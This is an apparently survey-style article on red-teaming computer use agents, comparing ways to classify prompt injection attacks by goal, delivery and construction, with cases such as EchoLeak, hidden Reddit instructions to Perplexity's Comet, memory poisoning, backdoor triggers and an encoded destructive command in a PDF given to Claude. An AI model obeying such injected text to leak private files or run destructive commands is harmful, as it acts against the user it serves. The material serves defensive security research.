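# Red-teaming computer use agents: classifying attacks by goal and by method

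## What red teams attack, and the parts of an attack

A computer use agent is an AI system that operates a browser or a whole desktop for a user. It takes in a screenshot or the text of a page, and it acts through the mouse, the keyboard or a terminal. Examples include OpenAI's Operator and the computer use versions of Anthropic's Claude. Red-teaming means attacking such a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Red teams need a way to sort the attacks they try, at least so they can notice which ones they have left out. Some published schemes sort attacks by what the attacker wants, some by how the attacker gets it, and a fair number mix the two.

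### The agent loop

The agent contains a language model that can also read images. Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025) break the agent's work into five steps in a Microsoft study, *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*. In the first step, perception, the agent captures a screenshot or the underlying structure of the page. It then combines this observation with the task instructions, its memory and the session history. The model reasons about what to do next. It emits a command, such as a click or typed text, which an ordinary program carries out. The agent observes the effect, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

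Suppose a user asks an agent to read a forum thread where people report what they paid for a spare part, and to update a spreadsheet with the prices. The first screenshot shows a desktop. The model decides to open the browser, the program clicks, and a second screenshot shows the browser window. Some turns later the thread is on the screen, and later still the agent types the prices into the spreadsheet. It may also write a note to its memory, such as which file the user keeps prices in, and read it the next week during a different task.

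The user wrote only one sentence of the text that the model processed, and strangers wrote much of the rest. Jones and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot tamper with the platform or the model but can put content into four kinds of input: web pages and posts, linked files such as PDFs, interface elements such as an overlay on top of a button, and tool outputs, including error messages and file listings. Attackers can also use the agent's memory, but with a delay, because the content usually has to come through one of the other inputs first. When an agent works from screenshots, the attacker's words can arrive as pixels, so a filter that inspects incoming text will miss them.

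Jones and colleagues also assume that the agent works inside the user's logged-in session, with the user's cookies and preferences, and that the user does not have to log in again between tasks. So the attacker does not need to steal a password, only to influence an agent that already has the user's permissions.

### From goal hijacking to indirect injection

This kind of influence is usually called prompt injection. Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* in September 2022, just after Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, asked to translate a sentence, obeyed an instruction inside the sentence instead. The name comes from SQL injection, an old attack in which a program pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the database executes the input as part of the command. A good remedy for SQL injection is to send the command and the input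 separately. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the architecture of the time.

Two months after the name appeared, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) divided the new attacks into goal hijacking and prompt leaking. In goal hijacking, the attacker makes the model print a chosen phrase instead of doing its job. In prompt leaking, the attacker makes it reveal the developer's hidden instructions. The paper's headline success rates, over 35 application prompts, were 58.6% for hijacking and 23.6% for leaking.

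That division is between two attacker goals rather than two techniques. The *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) classifies it under attackers' objectives and notes that the approach was the same for both, with only the malicious input changed. This is mostly right, though the wording of that input mattered a good deal. With the goal and point of entry unchanged, the leak worked 2.9% of the time when Perez and Ribeiro asked the model to print its instructions and 23.6% of the time when they asked it to spell-check them.

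In all of this the attacker was the person at the keyboard. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker affects someone else's session by leaving text where an application will retrieve it. They tried it on Bing Chat, with instructions in the invisible comments of a web page that the user had open, and on their own applications, which could search, handle email and keep notes. In one of these, the model saved part of the injected text to its notes. After they reset the session, the model behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation, and then the injection took effect again. These were demonstrations, and they give little idea of how often such attacks work. But the paper contains early forms of nearly every method of attacking computer use agents that red teams now study. The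 agents came later. In 2024, as Willison reported, Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could attack Anthropic's new computer use demonstration just by asking it to download and run a file.

### A formal definition

In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey), Damianakis and Psounis (2026) formalize what these cases have in common. The model receives a context C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), u is the user's message, and d is a set of data segments, which can be web pages, retrieved documents, tool outputs or the contents of memory. The model should follow s and u and treat d only as material to work on.

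The attacker writes a text x and gets it into the context. If x goes into u, the injection is direct. If it goes into one of the segments of d, the injection is indirect. Call the altered context T(C, x), and let R be the response that the model gives to it. A fixed yes-or-no test, the judge, decides whether R meets the attacker's objective O in violation of the rules in force. The attacker then looks for the text x that maximises

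Pr[ JUDGE(R, O) = True ], with R drawn from LLM(T(C, x)).

An attack's success is a probability because a language model samples its output, so the same forum post can succeed against an agent on one run and fail on the next. For a computer use agent, R has to stand for a whole sequence of clicks and keystrokes, and the natural judge is a script that checks afterwards whether the file is gone from the machine.

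According to the vendors' documents that Damianakis and Psounis summarise, a model should not obey text in d. Those documents rank the channels a model reads. The provider's and developer's instructions rank above the user's message, while web pages, tool outputs, uploaded files and automatically saved memory have no authority. A model can still obey text in d because it learns this ranking in training, more or less reliably, and receives all the channels as tokens in one context. Some injected texts exploit this by imitating the format of a higher channel.

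### Injection and jailbreaking

Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. He says a prompt injection requires trusted and untrusted text to be joined together, while a jailbreak tries to subvert the safety filters built into the model (quoted in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*).

Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by its method. A jailbreak attacks the model's safety training to get content that the model has learned to refuse. In an injection, attacker text overrides the instructions of an application or a user. An attack can therefore be both. Text that makes a shop's support bot recommend a competitor is an injection, but it breaks no safety rule. A trick question put to a model with no system prompt may be a jailbreak, but there is no instruction for it to override.

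*Attack Atlas* (Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues, 2024), a practitioners' guide written largely at IBM, separates jailbreaks from injections differently. It lists attacks that tell a model to ignore its instructions as jailbreaks, though the definition by mechanism makes them textbook injections. That definition seems more useful for agents. When an agent emails a file to a stranger, the problem is usually that it obeyed the wrong person, since sending files is part of its job and safety training doesn't forbid it.

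### Goal, delivery, construction and search procedure

If an injection is a method, it still has parts, and people often run them together. Damianakis and Psounis pull four things apart.

The goal is the outcome the attacker wants, such as a leaked file. Delivery is the route by which the attacker's text reaches the agent, such as a forum post, an email, an image or a stored memory. It includes whether the injection is direct or indirect and any trick that hides the text from human readers. Construction is how the text is built to make the model comply, apart from what it requests and how it arrives. Damianakis and Psounis classify attacks only by construction, into six classes.

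Nearly all the injected texts in *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones et al., 2025), a test suite for computer use agents, follow one template: a marker of urgency, then the harmful request, then a pretext that makes the request look like a necessary step in whatever the page is about. The suite uses this template for 24 different requests.

The search procedure is how the red team found the text. Someone may have written it by hand, or asked another model for candidates and kept the best. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, describes a study by Nasr, Carlini and others that used several procedures. One trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, letting it probe the defended system over 32 sessions of five rounds each. Another was a competition with 500 people and a $20,000 prize fund. A reader often could not tell from the finished text which procedure produced it, and the agent has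 no access to that history. Red teams need some procedure because they cannot try every possible text. Damianakis and Psounis put the number of texts only 50 tokens long at around 10^250.

The procedures an attacker can use depend on their access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute which changes of wording push it towards the wanted output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Rawat and colleagues note that red teams in practice often have only black-box access. The attacker in Liao and colleagues' work is more restricted still. It cannot see the user's request, the agent's prompts or the weights, and it can write only where a site normally lets people type. Liao and colleagues criticise earlier work for letting the attacker control whole web pages. They do give their own attacker one advantage, in that the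 injected text names a particular file on the user's machine. They argue that a test needs a definite target so that a script can check the result, and that a real attacker could guess common file names.

Goals and methods are easy to confuse. Jones and colleagues' list of adversary goals includes stealing data and running the attacker's code, but also deceiving the agent with overlays and bypassing the step where the user confirms an action. The last two are methods of achieving some other goal, and a red team that counted them as goals achieved would still have to say what the attacker gained. The list also includes poisoning the agent's memory, which is harder to classify.

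### One goal by three methods, and one method for two goals

Back to the user with the spreadsheet. The same computer holds a private file of account details, and an attacker wants it sent out.

Security engineers sort goals into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that information does not reach people who should not have it, so sending out the accounts file breaches confidentiality. Integrity means that data stay accurate and trustworthy. Availability means that people can access their data and systems when they need them.

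The attacker's first option is to post a reply in the forum thread. The reply gives a price, like the others, but also says that anyone recording these prices must first upload the accounts file to a certain address. When the agent scrolls down and takes a screenshot, the reply becomes part of d. If the model treats it as an instruction, the next click opens the file manager instead of the spreadsheet. The agent still has to find the file, open the upload page and complete the transfer, and it can fail at any of these steps. If it succeeds and then fills in the spreadsheet, the user may not notice anything wrong. In a similar case published by Liao and colleagues, a forum comment mixes a harmful instruction with legitimate steps for installing software.

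A second attacker plants content in a page instead of the thread. When the agent summarised that page last week, the content led it to save a note that price updates require sending a copy of the accounts file to that address. Today the agent loads the note as it starts work and sends the file by the same upload. Insertion, the moment the attacker's content enters the system, comes a week before activation, the moment it changes what the agent does. An investigator who read only today's thread would find no attack, because the thread is harmless. In the notation above, the note is still a segment of d, so this remains an indirect injection with a different delivery.

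The third attacker has tampered with the model itself. The backdoored model behaves normally until a trigger appears, which might be an ordinary phrase in the thread. No page or memory entry contains an instruction to upload anything. The formula doesn't cover this case, because it describes an attacker who changes the context C but not the LLM. The attack also requires quite different access, and Liao and colleagues exclude it by assuming that nobody can modify the agent's components or weights. Greshake and colleagues had already noted that indirect injection resembles a backdoor but takes less skill and almost no control over the model.

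If the attacker instead wants the accounts file deleted, only the request inside the forum post has to change. The thread, the pretext and the procedure that found the wording can all stay the same. The class of goal changes too, although the new class is debatable. Liao and colleagues count deleting a file under integrity, and keep availability for attacks such as stopping a system service or filling up the disk. A user who needs the accounts this afternoon could fairly call the deletion a loss of availability. A rate reported for "integrity attacks" therefore depends on a classification that another team could reasonably make differently.

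The attacker also needs different things from the agent for each goal. Willison's "lethal trifecta" lists three conditions for stealing data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Deleting the file does not require external communication, so blocking the agent's outgoing connections would stop the theft but not the deletion. Willison concedes that his trifecta covers only theft, and for that reason welcomes a rule from Meta that counts changing a system's state alongside external communication.

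### What an attack success rate measures

Red teams usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of either attack attempts or test scenarios in which the attacker achieves the goal. These two rates can differ for the same agent. The formal definition above concerns a single attempt, but Liao and colleagues run each of their 864 test examples three times and count an attack as successful if any run succeeds. If an attack worked on 20% of runs, and the runs were independent, it would succeed at least once in three runs about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³).

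An attack also needs a competent agent to succeed. To distinguish agents that resist an attack from agents that try and fail, Liao and colleagues had a language model read the record of each run and judge whether the agent at least tried to carry out the attacker's request. An agent built on GPT-4o tried in 92.5% of examples, and the attack succeeded in 66.2%. A low success rate may therefore reflect only the agent's lack of skill, and that protection weakens as agents improve.

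The success of an attack also depends on where the agent starts. In the main tests, the agent starts on the page that contains the injection, so that failing to find the page isn't counted as resisting the attack. Attacks on the computer use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 42.9% of the time on the full set of examples, and 100% of the time on 50 examples picked because they had worked best across agents. The rate on those 50 fell to 50% when the agent started from the beginning of the task and had to find its own way.

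Operator pauses to ask for approval before critical actions and when it detects a possible injection. Liao and colleagues count an attack as blocked if such a check stops the harmful step, assuming the user would refuse. The attack success rate is 7.6% under that assumption, but 30.9% if the user approves everything without looking.

Two agents can have the same attack success rate for different reasons. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, the newest model in the study (early 2026), succeeded on 50% of the 50 selected examples when the agent started from the beginning of the task, the same rate as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In all 25 failed attacks on Opus 4.6, the model recognised the injection and carried on with the user's task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognised none of the injections, and 15 of the 25 failed attacks on it failed because it never reached the page.

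## The case for classifying by how the injected text is built

An attacker who wants the accounts file can move the injected text from a forum post to an email, change its subject from spare parts to software, and reword most of its sentences. The text may still work on the model in the same way. Damianakis and Psounis base their taxonomy, PIAtlas, on this observation, so it leaves out the attacker's goal, the delivery and the search procedure.

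Liao and colleagues' test suite contains 24 attacks when counted by goal but little more than one when counted by construction, because nearly all of them share a template.

Damianakis and Psounis also have a practical reason for preferring to classify attacks by construction. They expect that paraphrasing an attack can produce others with the same construction, but will rarely produce one with a different construction. If so, a red team that keeps rewording its first successful attack will miss most of the others, and should instead start afresh from each construction. They present this as an implication for the design of red-teaming, but have not yet compared the two approaches to see whether theirs is faster.

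Rawat and colleagues argued in 2024 that classifying attacks this way also helps defenders, because different kinds of text call for different filters. Role-playing attacks tend to be long and elaborate, so a classifier can often recognise them, whereas a simple rule can catch a malicious web address. An application that accepts only short English sentences may not need a filter for encoded text. Damianakis and Psounis count Rawat and colleagues' scheme among the closest to their own, but it covers only single-message attacks, not agents, and its categories overlap.

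An earlier paper, *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (2023), divides an injected prompt into three components: a framework component that fits in with the application's normal flow, a separator that makes the model disregard what came before, and a disruptor that contains the malicious question. This division already separates the attacker's request from the text that gets the model to act on it. PIAtlas is an attempt to count the ways of building that text.

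### Six decisions and six classes

Damianakis and Psounis hold the attacker's request constant and ask what else in the text the attacker can change to make the model comply. They describe how a model handles an instruction in its context as six decisions. The model reads the text, identifies who it comes from, recognizes it as an instruction and ranks it against the others, considers any reasons to comply, determines what situation it is in, and chooses a form for its answer. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and each part defines a class of attack.

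They offer this as a simplified account of how a model behaves, so the network need not contain six corresponding components. The account has some outside support, because OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, gives guidance on every decision except how to read the text.

In the running example, the request is to upload the accounts file to a certain address. The forum reply described earlier, which presents the upload as a rule for anyone recording prices, is instruction manipulation, in which the attacker changes the instruction itself. A blunt order to upload the file or to abandon the user's task would belong to the same class. Such texts work because developers train models to follow instructions, and because models only weakly separate instructions from the material they work on. To defend against them, developers can train a model to rank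 instructions by their source, or add a detector that flags when an agent has drifted from the user's task.

In structural spoofing, the attacker disguises where the injected text comes from. The reply presents the same request as a notice from the agent's own software or as the output of a tool. Models learn in training to trust the format of a conversation, with its role labels and special markers, so they extend some of that trust to injected text that imitates it. The matching defence is to separate trusted from untrusted text structurally, for instance by marking everything that comes from outside.

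Obfuscation makes the injected text less legible. The upload request might appear in code, in another language, or in fragments that the model has to put together. Filters and defensive training deal mostly with plain, familiar text, while the model can read much more. A filter should therefore decode the text before inspecting it, and it can also flag strings that are unlikely to occur in ordinary language.

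The attacker could instead leave the request in plain words and add a reason to comply, which is social engineering. The poster might claim to run the forum, or write that the prices will disappear tonight unless the file arrives. Models become susceptible to this pressure by learning from human writing, and training them to be helpful makes them more so. Developers can train a model to resist persuasion. They can also check claims of authority outside the prompt, which seems more dependable because the attacker's wording can't affect the check.

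Scenario framing changes the context in which the model evaluates the request. Here the reply might claim that the agent is running in a test environment and that the accounts file is a dummy. A model's safety training and how it decides whose instructions to follow are both tied to its usual role as an assistant, and the frame replaces that role or its setting. The proposed defences are to train the model to respond consistently under different frames and to limit the personas it may adopt.

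Finally, output coercion constrains the form of the response. The injected text might dictate how the agent's answer begins, or forbid the agent to ask the user for confirmation. A model produces its answer one token at a time, and once it starts to comply, it tends to continue. Developers can check the output before anything acts on it, and they can limit who writes the opening words of a response.

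The pairing of classes with defences is still a proposal. Damianakis and Psounis list testing released defences class by class as future work.

### Two hard cases, and the rules for changing the list

PIAtlas labels pieces of text, each the shortest stretch that changes one of the six parts, so an attack with several such pieces can have several labels. The six classes are divided into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. The annotator looks only at the text and applies the tests in a fixed order, first decoding any hidden or encoded text, because the other tests depend on what it says, and checking for instruction manipulation last.

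Claims of authority are hard to classify. If a poster writes in an ordinary sentence that he administers the forum and needs the file, the attack is social engineering, because the sentence gives a reason to comply. If he makes the same claim under a label that imitates those on system messages, it is structural spoofing, because the label changes the text's apparent source. The distinction has some practical use, since a filter that strips out fake labels would stop the spoofed version but not the ordinary sentence. An injection that uses a fake system label and also gives the model a new persona counts as both structural spoofing and scenario framing.

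Hidden text is harder to classify. A browser doesn't display the comments in a page's HTML source, but a model that reads the source receives them as ordinary words, so Damianakis and Psounis treat an HTML comment as a way of delivering the text, outside the taxonomy. Invisible Unicode characters count as obfuscation because they change the characters that the model receives.

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, instead describe each attack along nine dimensions, one of which is whether the user would see the injected content. On that dimension, the HTML comment and the invisible characters both count as hidden. This grouping is more useful than PIAtlas's to a company that relies on people reviewing pages, but less useful to someone training a model.

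Damianakis and Psounis say in advance what would change their list. A new class must work through a mechanism that no existing class covers, and it must be more than a technique of an existing class. It must also appear in at least three independent public sources or incidents and have a distinct kind of defence against it. Two classes should merge if models turn out to make both decisions as one, or if every technique in one class fits in the other without a change of mechanism.

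Damianakis and Psounis concede that merging social engineering with scenario framing would still make sense, although it would lose the distinction between giving the model a reason to comply and changing the apparent situation. *AttackEval* (2026) uses only three groups. Syntactic attacks work on the surface form of the text, contextual attacks exploit the order in which a model processes it, and semantic or social attacks exploit the model's alignment training. *AttackEval* classes text announcing that the task is already complete as a contextual attack, while PIAtlas puts a faked completion under structural spoofing. Neither number of categories is plainly wrong. Under Damianakis and Psounis's merging rule, the right number depends on how models actually decide whether to comply, but their evidence comes from the texts of attacks rather than from inside any model.

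### What the labelled attacks show

Damianakis and Psounis collected 868,374 records from twenty public datasets. Nearly half were exact duplicates, which left 444,498 distinct attack instructions. They labelled 8,663 of these in template form, with a placeholder replacing the attacker's request where it could be separated from the rest of the text. The curated set consists of 4,663 templates from thirteen benchmarks. The other 4,000 come from LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant and could revise their attacks as they went.

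A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, assigned the labels and had to quote the words that justified each one. To check it, the first author labelled 300 records without seeing the model's labels or the name of the dataset. Agreement, measured by micro-F1, was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. This score pools all the labels, penalises both missing and surplus ones, and equals 1 for a perfect match. The two sets of labels matched exactly on classes for 87.3% of records, but on techniques for only 56%.

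These figures show that the written rules are clear enough for a model to apply them much as their author does. Instruction manipulation appears in almost every record, which could have inflated the score, but agreement corrected for chance was at least 0.90 for every class. It is much less clear whether someone outside the project would assign the same labels. The only human annotator was one of the scheme's two creators, and Damianakis and Psounis say that their check can't measure agreement between people. They also did not compare labelling models from different families.

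Agreement about a text also can't show why a model followed it. A template may contain a fake system label and an emotional appeal, and perhaps only the label had an effect. To find out, someone would have to remove one piece at a time and rerun the attack. Rawat and colleagues had already warned that the elements behind a successful attack are hard to identify and may work only in combination.

The labels show that attackers combine constructions, though this partly follows from the labelling rules. The median curated template has two classes and three techniques, and none has more than five classes. The placeholder usually counts as a plain command, which is a form of instruction manipulation, so that class appears in 99.2% of curated templates. A template with two classes is therefore nearly always instruction manipulation plus one other class.

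The share of templates with three or more classes is more informative, because these templates must combine at least two constructions besides instruction manipulation. That share is just under a quarter of the curated set and about 77% of the competition sample. People seem to combine constructions mainly when they have a defence to get past, though the evidence comes from one competition about email.

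Damianakis and Psounis also tested whether attacks built the same way resemble one another as texts. They used a text encoder, a model that converts similar texts into similar lists of numbers, and set it to represent rhetorical strategy instead of topic. They then grouped the curated templates by similarity without using the labels. The groups matched the labels with a score of 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Grouping the templates by source benchmark scored 0.40, so the encoder captured something about construction that the benchmarks' styles do not account for.

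The result was poor across benchmarks, however. On a map with ten groups, two templates from different benchmarks that used identical techniques fell into the same group only 0.3% of the time, compared with about 15% for random pairs. Damianakis and Psounis attribute this to the encoder, which is still sensitive to each benchmark's wording. They may be right, but it remains a conjecture that constructions form separate regions a red team could explore one by one.

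### Forty-four earlier schemes and the missing seventh class

Damianakis and Psounis took 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and label schemes and tried to place all 1,488 of their categories in PIAtlas. They could place 779 in at least one class. The other 709 are based on other properties, such as the attacker's goal, the delivery, the stage of the attack or the kind of access.

Nearly half the categories in schemes for classifying attacks describe something other than how the text is built, which supports Damianakis and Psounis's complaint that the field mixes its criteria. The schemes also differ widely in how they divide up the ways of building the text. The 2023 HackAPrompt competition produced a list of 29 techniques, while the Open-Prompt-Injection benchmark has five. Structural spoofing is a category in only 8 of the 29 schemes that Damianakis and Psounis compare most closely, even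 though attackers used it in about three-quarters of the competition templates.

Damianakis and Psounis also report that no category required a seventh class. This is limited evidence, because their sorting rules were very unlikely to leave a category over. An injected text that passes no other test counts as instruction manipulation, and a trick that isn't in the text goes to another axis. A better test would hold the request, the delivery and all six parts constant, change something else in the text, and see whether the model's compliance changed. Damianakis and Psounis accept that their comparison is evidence and not proof, and that such a change in compliance would add a class.

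McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, shares their distrust of wording, because a model can turn many different sentences into the same action. But he concludes that labels should follow what the attacker intends, including which tools the attack targets and what effects it has. He divides an injection into seven components: carrier, delivery vector, concealment, context-break, privilege escalation, payload and return channel. Only the context-break and the privilege escalation seem close to construction in the PIAtlas sense. McHugh writes partly for threat intelligence teams, who have to compare whole attacks across incidents, and a record of construction alone would leave out most of what they need.

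### Incidents where the ingenuity was in the delivery

Damianakis and Psounis mapped thirteen named incidents, disclosed between 2024 and 2026, to their classes. Instruction manipulation appears in all thirteen, structural spoofing in five, social engineering, scenario framing and output coercion in two each, and obfuscation in one. Counting documented variants would add one incident each to structural spoofing and obfuscation. They assigned no incident to more than three classes.

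EchoLeak is the best known of these attacks. In June 2025, the security firm Aim Labs disclosed that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak private data without the user clicking on anything. The email's instructions addressed the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the classifier meant to catch injections missed them. The instructions read like routine steps, and the email asked that nobody mention it, citing compliance. In PIAtlas, this is instruction manipulation with some social engineering.

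But the attack needed more than a well-built text. Copilot retrieved the email automatically, and its reply included an image link in a format that the product's link filter did not catch. The data then left through an image request to an approved address. None of these steps appears in the classification, so a developer who fixed only the weakness that PIAtlas describes would still have left a way for data to get out.

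Perplexity's Comet browser is a starker example because the construction was so simple. Researchers at Brave, a rival browser company, hid a plain instruction behind a spoiler tag on Reddit, and the browsing agent followed it. In a follow-up, they put faint text in an image, which the agent read from a screenshot. PIAtlas classes both as plain commands, and more or less does the same for a fully visible sentence that another firm used to redirect OpenAI's Atlas browser. Leaving variants aside, four of the thirteen incidents are labelled only as instruction manipulation. It is useful to know that these attacks worked without persuasive text, but a red team that varied only the construction would have had no reason to try a spoiler tag.

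Damianakis and Psounis say much of this themselves. They write that delivery was the trick that mattered in many incidents, and that PIAtlas explains "which subversion mechanisms an attack uses, not where most attack effort goes". They limit its scope because they think one taxonomy should classify one thing, and they record delivery separately. They expect new channels, such as an agent's memory, to carry familiar constructions.

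This answer is consistent, and it is unfair to fault a classification of texts for not classifying channels. But people can mistake it for a classification of attacks in general. Damianakis and Psounis call the six classes an approximation of the attack space, and a team that had tested all six could easily believe it had covered the ways of attacking an agent, when it might have tried only one channel.

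PIAtlas also leaves out some attacks on agents that work from screenshots. An attacker can alter the pixels of an image so that a model reacts in the intended way, even though the image contains no words. PIAtlas excludes such images because they have no readable instruction to classify. If an image does contain words, the words get a label and the image counts as delivery. The result is odd because researchers can use the same kind of optimisation to find a meaningless string of characters, which is usually classed as obfuscation, or a meaningless pattern of pixels, which has no place in the taxonomy.

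### Whether the text is enough

Chang and colleagues object to classifying the injected text in isolation. In their example, a document asks the reader to send the completed report to an address below. An agent should report this sentence as content if the user asked for a summary, but it is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. They therefore classify the instruction together with the user's task and the system the agent works in.

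This objection doesn't refute PIAtlas. Damianakis and Psounis define an injection as having to override somebody's instructions, so context determines whether there is an attack before anyone classifies how it was built. The objection is stronger against using construction to detect attacks, because a plain command, the simplest construction in the taxonomy, can look exactly like an instruction that the user wants the agent to follow.

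In October 2024, the security firm HiddenLayer published an attack on the computer use version of Claude, and both teams classified it. The user asks Claude to follow the set-up instructions in a PDF, and the PDF contains a destructive command. Claude rejected the plain command, but an encoded version with instructions to decode it succeeded. Damianakis and Psounis label the attack as obfuscation, instruction manipulation and scenario framing. They include scenario framing because the text falsely claimed that the machine was a sandbox for security testing. Chang and colleagues also record that the text needed decoding, but they have no label for the claim about the sandbox. They add that the attack was on the topic of the user's task and left that task intact, because the command was presented as one of the set-up steps.

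The case supports both positions. The attacker's goal was the same each time, and whether Claude complied seems to have depended on how the text was built. But the attack also relied on the user having told the agent to follow the instructions in the PDF, which the PDF itself doesn't show.

Chang and colleagues tried to show experimentally that an attack's relation to the user's task matters. They took 40 attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, all of which had failed against GPT-5.6 Luna. Another model rewrote each attack so that it depended on a condition, concerned the subject of the user's task, and changed only the content of an action instead of adding a new one. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks succeeded. These successes could have come from the condition, the closeness to the user's task, the more modest goal, or the new wording. They are therefore not clear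 evidence against PIAtlas, which doesn't classify attacks by their relation to the user's task but does count a condition as a construction, under instruction manipulation.

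## The case for recording method and goal as separate dimensions

Several research groups argue that a red team should separately record how an injected text is constructed, what it requests and how it reached the agent. In their view, an attacker makes these choices more or less separately, so a scheme that records only one of them loses information that a tester or defender will want. For example, Chang and colleagues use nine dimensions, ASPIRE records a consequence, a method and an environment for each attack, and MemSecBench sorts attacks on memory along four axes.

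In the spreadsheet user's case, blocking uploads stops the theft but not the deletion, whichever method the attacker uses. A filter that removed instructions from web pages would stop the forum reply, whatever it requested, but not the backdoor. A defender who has recorded only goals, or only methods, can't predict the effects of both defences.

### Two classifications in one benchmark

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) introduces b3, a benchmark for comparing the language models inside agents. A model receives its whole context afresh at every step, so b3 can test it at just the step where the attacker's text enters the context, without running the agent from start to finish. The paper calls this frozen step a threat snapshot. Each snapshot consists of the context, a rule for inserting the attack, and a function that scores the model's output from 0 to 1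 by how closely it matches what the attacker wanted.

Each snapshot has two classifications, one of which pairs an attack vector with an objective. The vector is direct if the attacker is the user, and indirect if the attack text arrives in a document, a retrieved file, a memory entry, a tool's output or a tool's definition. There are six objectives. Data exfiltration covers stealing the system prompt, the chat history or data the agent can reach. Content injection puts a phishing link or malicious code into the agent's answer. Decision and behaviour manipulation changes a score, a ranking or a recommendation. Denial of service includes exhausting resources, ending a task early and making the agent talk about only one subject. In system and tool compromise, the agent calls a forbidden tool, or an allowed one with the wrong parameters. Content policy bypass gets the model to write harmful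 content it should refuse to write.

These objectives mix goals with methods. In one snapshot, a planted court filing causes a legal assistant to email protected witness information to an outsider, which Bazinska and colleagues label data exfiltration. In another, a user gets a corporate assistant to email all employees in the chief executive's name, which they label system and tool compromise. Both attackers make an agent send an email it shouldn't, but the second label describes how the attacker used the agent and doesn't specify what the attacker gained from the false announcement.

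The other classification is by task type, meaning the function of the model that the attack affects. An attack can change the model's message, its tool calls or both, and it can arrive directly or indirectly, which gives six combinations. Bazinska and colleagues added this classification because developers may build message writing and tool calling into a model differently, so the same model could be robust in one and weak in the other. They name the two combinations that affect both kinds of output after goals, calling the direct one "context extraction" and the indirect one "denial of AI service", which makes the classification a little inconsistent. For example, an attack in which a poisoned tool description makes an agent leak the user's chat history extracts context, but they have to count it as indirect tool invocation.

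### What b3 found when it compared models

The benchmark has ten applications, each with three levels of defence: a short system prompt, a longer one with extra harmless material in the context, and the short prompt with the same model added as a judge. Bazinska and colleagues turned the snapshots into a game, and 947 people attacked them, each facing one of seven models. The players produced 194,331 distinct attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. For the benchmark, Bazinska and colleagues kept 210 that worked best across all seven models, 21 per application.

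The vulnerability score of a model m on a set of snapshots T is

V(m, T) = the mean of s, taken over every snapshot in T, every attack for that application, and five repetitions,

where s is the score of one output. This is an average degree of success, so it isn't quite an attack success rate. The classification enters the formula through T. If T contains all the snapshots, V is an overall score. If it contains only the indirect ones, V measures something narrower, and the order of the models can change.

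Bazinska and colleagues tested 34 models available by late 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked first overall and Claude Sonnet 4.5 second, both with reasoning enabled, meaning they worked through intermediate steps before answering. Reasoning made most models more secure, but not the smallest ones. Larger models were not reliably safer than smaller ones in the same family. More capable models tended to be more secure, but the two most capable, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked only 8th and 14th. Closed models generally did better than those with public weights, perhaps partly because companies put extra filters around them.

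The most interesting result for the choice of taxonomy is that the best and worst models stayed much the same across the three levels of defence but changed with the task type. A developer whose agent mostly calls tools might therefore choose a different model from one whose agent mostly writes reports, and a single overall score would not show why.

The evidence for this is weaker than the number of attacks suggests. The ten applications in b3 cover every vector, objective and task type, but only seven of the twelve possible pairs of vector and objective. Data exfiltration is the only objective tested with both direct and indirect delivery. If a model does badly on denial of service, the results can't show whether the goal or the indirect delivery is responsible. Three of the six task types are also tested by only one application each. A model's score for direct instruction override measures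 how readily it swears while acting as a mental health chatbot, and its score for denial of AI service measures whether a poisoned memory can make it talk only about Winnie the Pooh.

Bazinska and colleagues checked whether their choice of snapshots affected the ranking of models. They wrote ten more snapshots with similar vectors but different objectives from the same six categories, and had a model adapt the attacks. The new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.75, where 1 would mean the same order. They consider this good enough because about 97% of random rankings had a lower correlation. But one would expect that percentage when ranking about seven models, so the check probably didn't include all 34.

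b3 tests one model call at a time, so its results also give little information about the rest of an agent. Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how likely an agent is to retrieve the poisoned document at all. That likelihood matters a good deal for a computer use agent. Liao and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often when the agent had to find its own way to the page.

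### Objectives crossed with capabilities

The current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It sorts attacks on generative AI first by what the attacker wants to compromise and then by what the attacker must control.

They give four attacker objectives. Availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise are close to the three usual categories in security engineering. The fourth, misuse enablement, means getting around restrictions the system's owner has placed on its use, as a jailbreak does. They also give four attacker capabilities. An attacker with query access can send inputs to the model, and one with resource control can change the documents or web pages the model will read. Training data control lets the attacker insert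 or modify training examples, and model control lets the attacker change the model's parameters.

Vassilev and colleagues draw each objective as a circle, divide its outer ring by capability, and attach the names of attacks to the ring. They list some attacks several times because an attacker can use one technique for different goals. Their index lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy, with the same identification number each time, and prompt injection in general under all four objectives.

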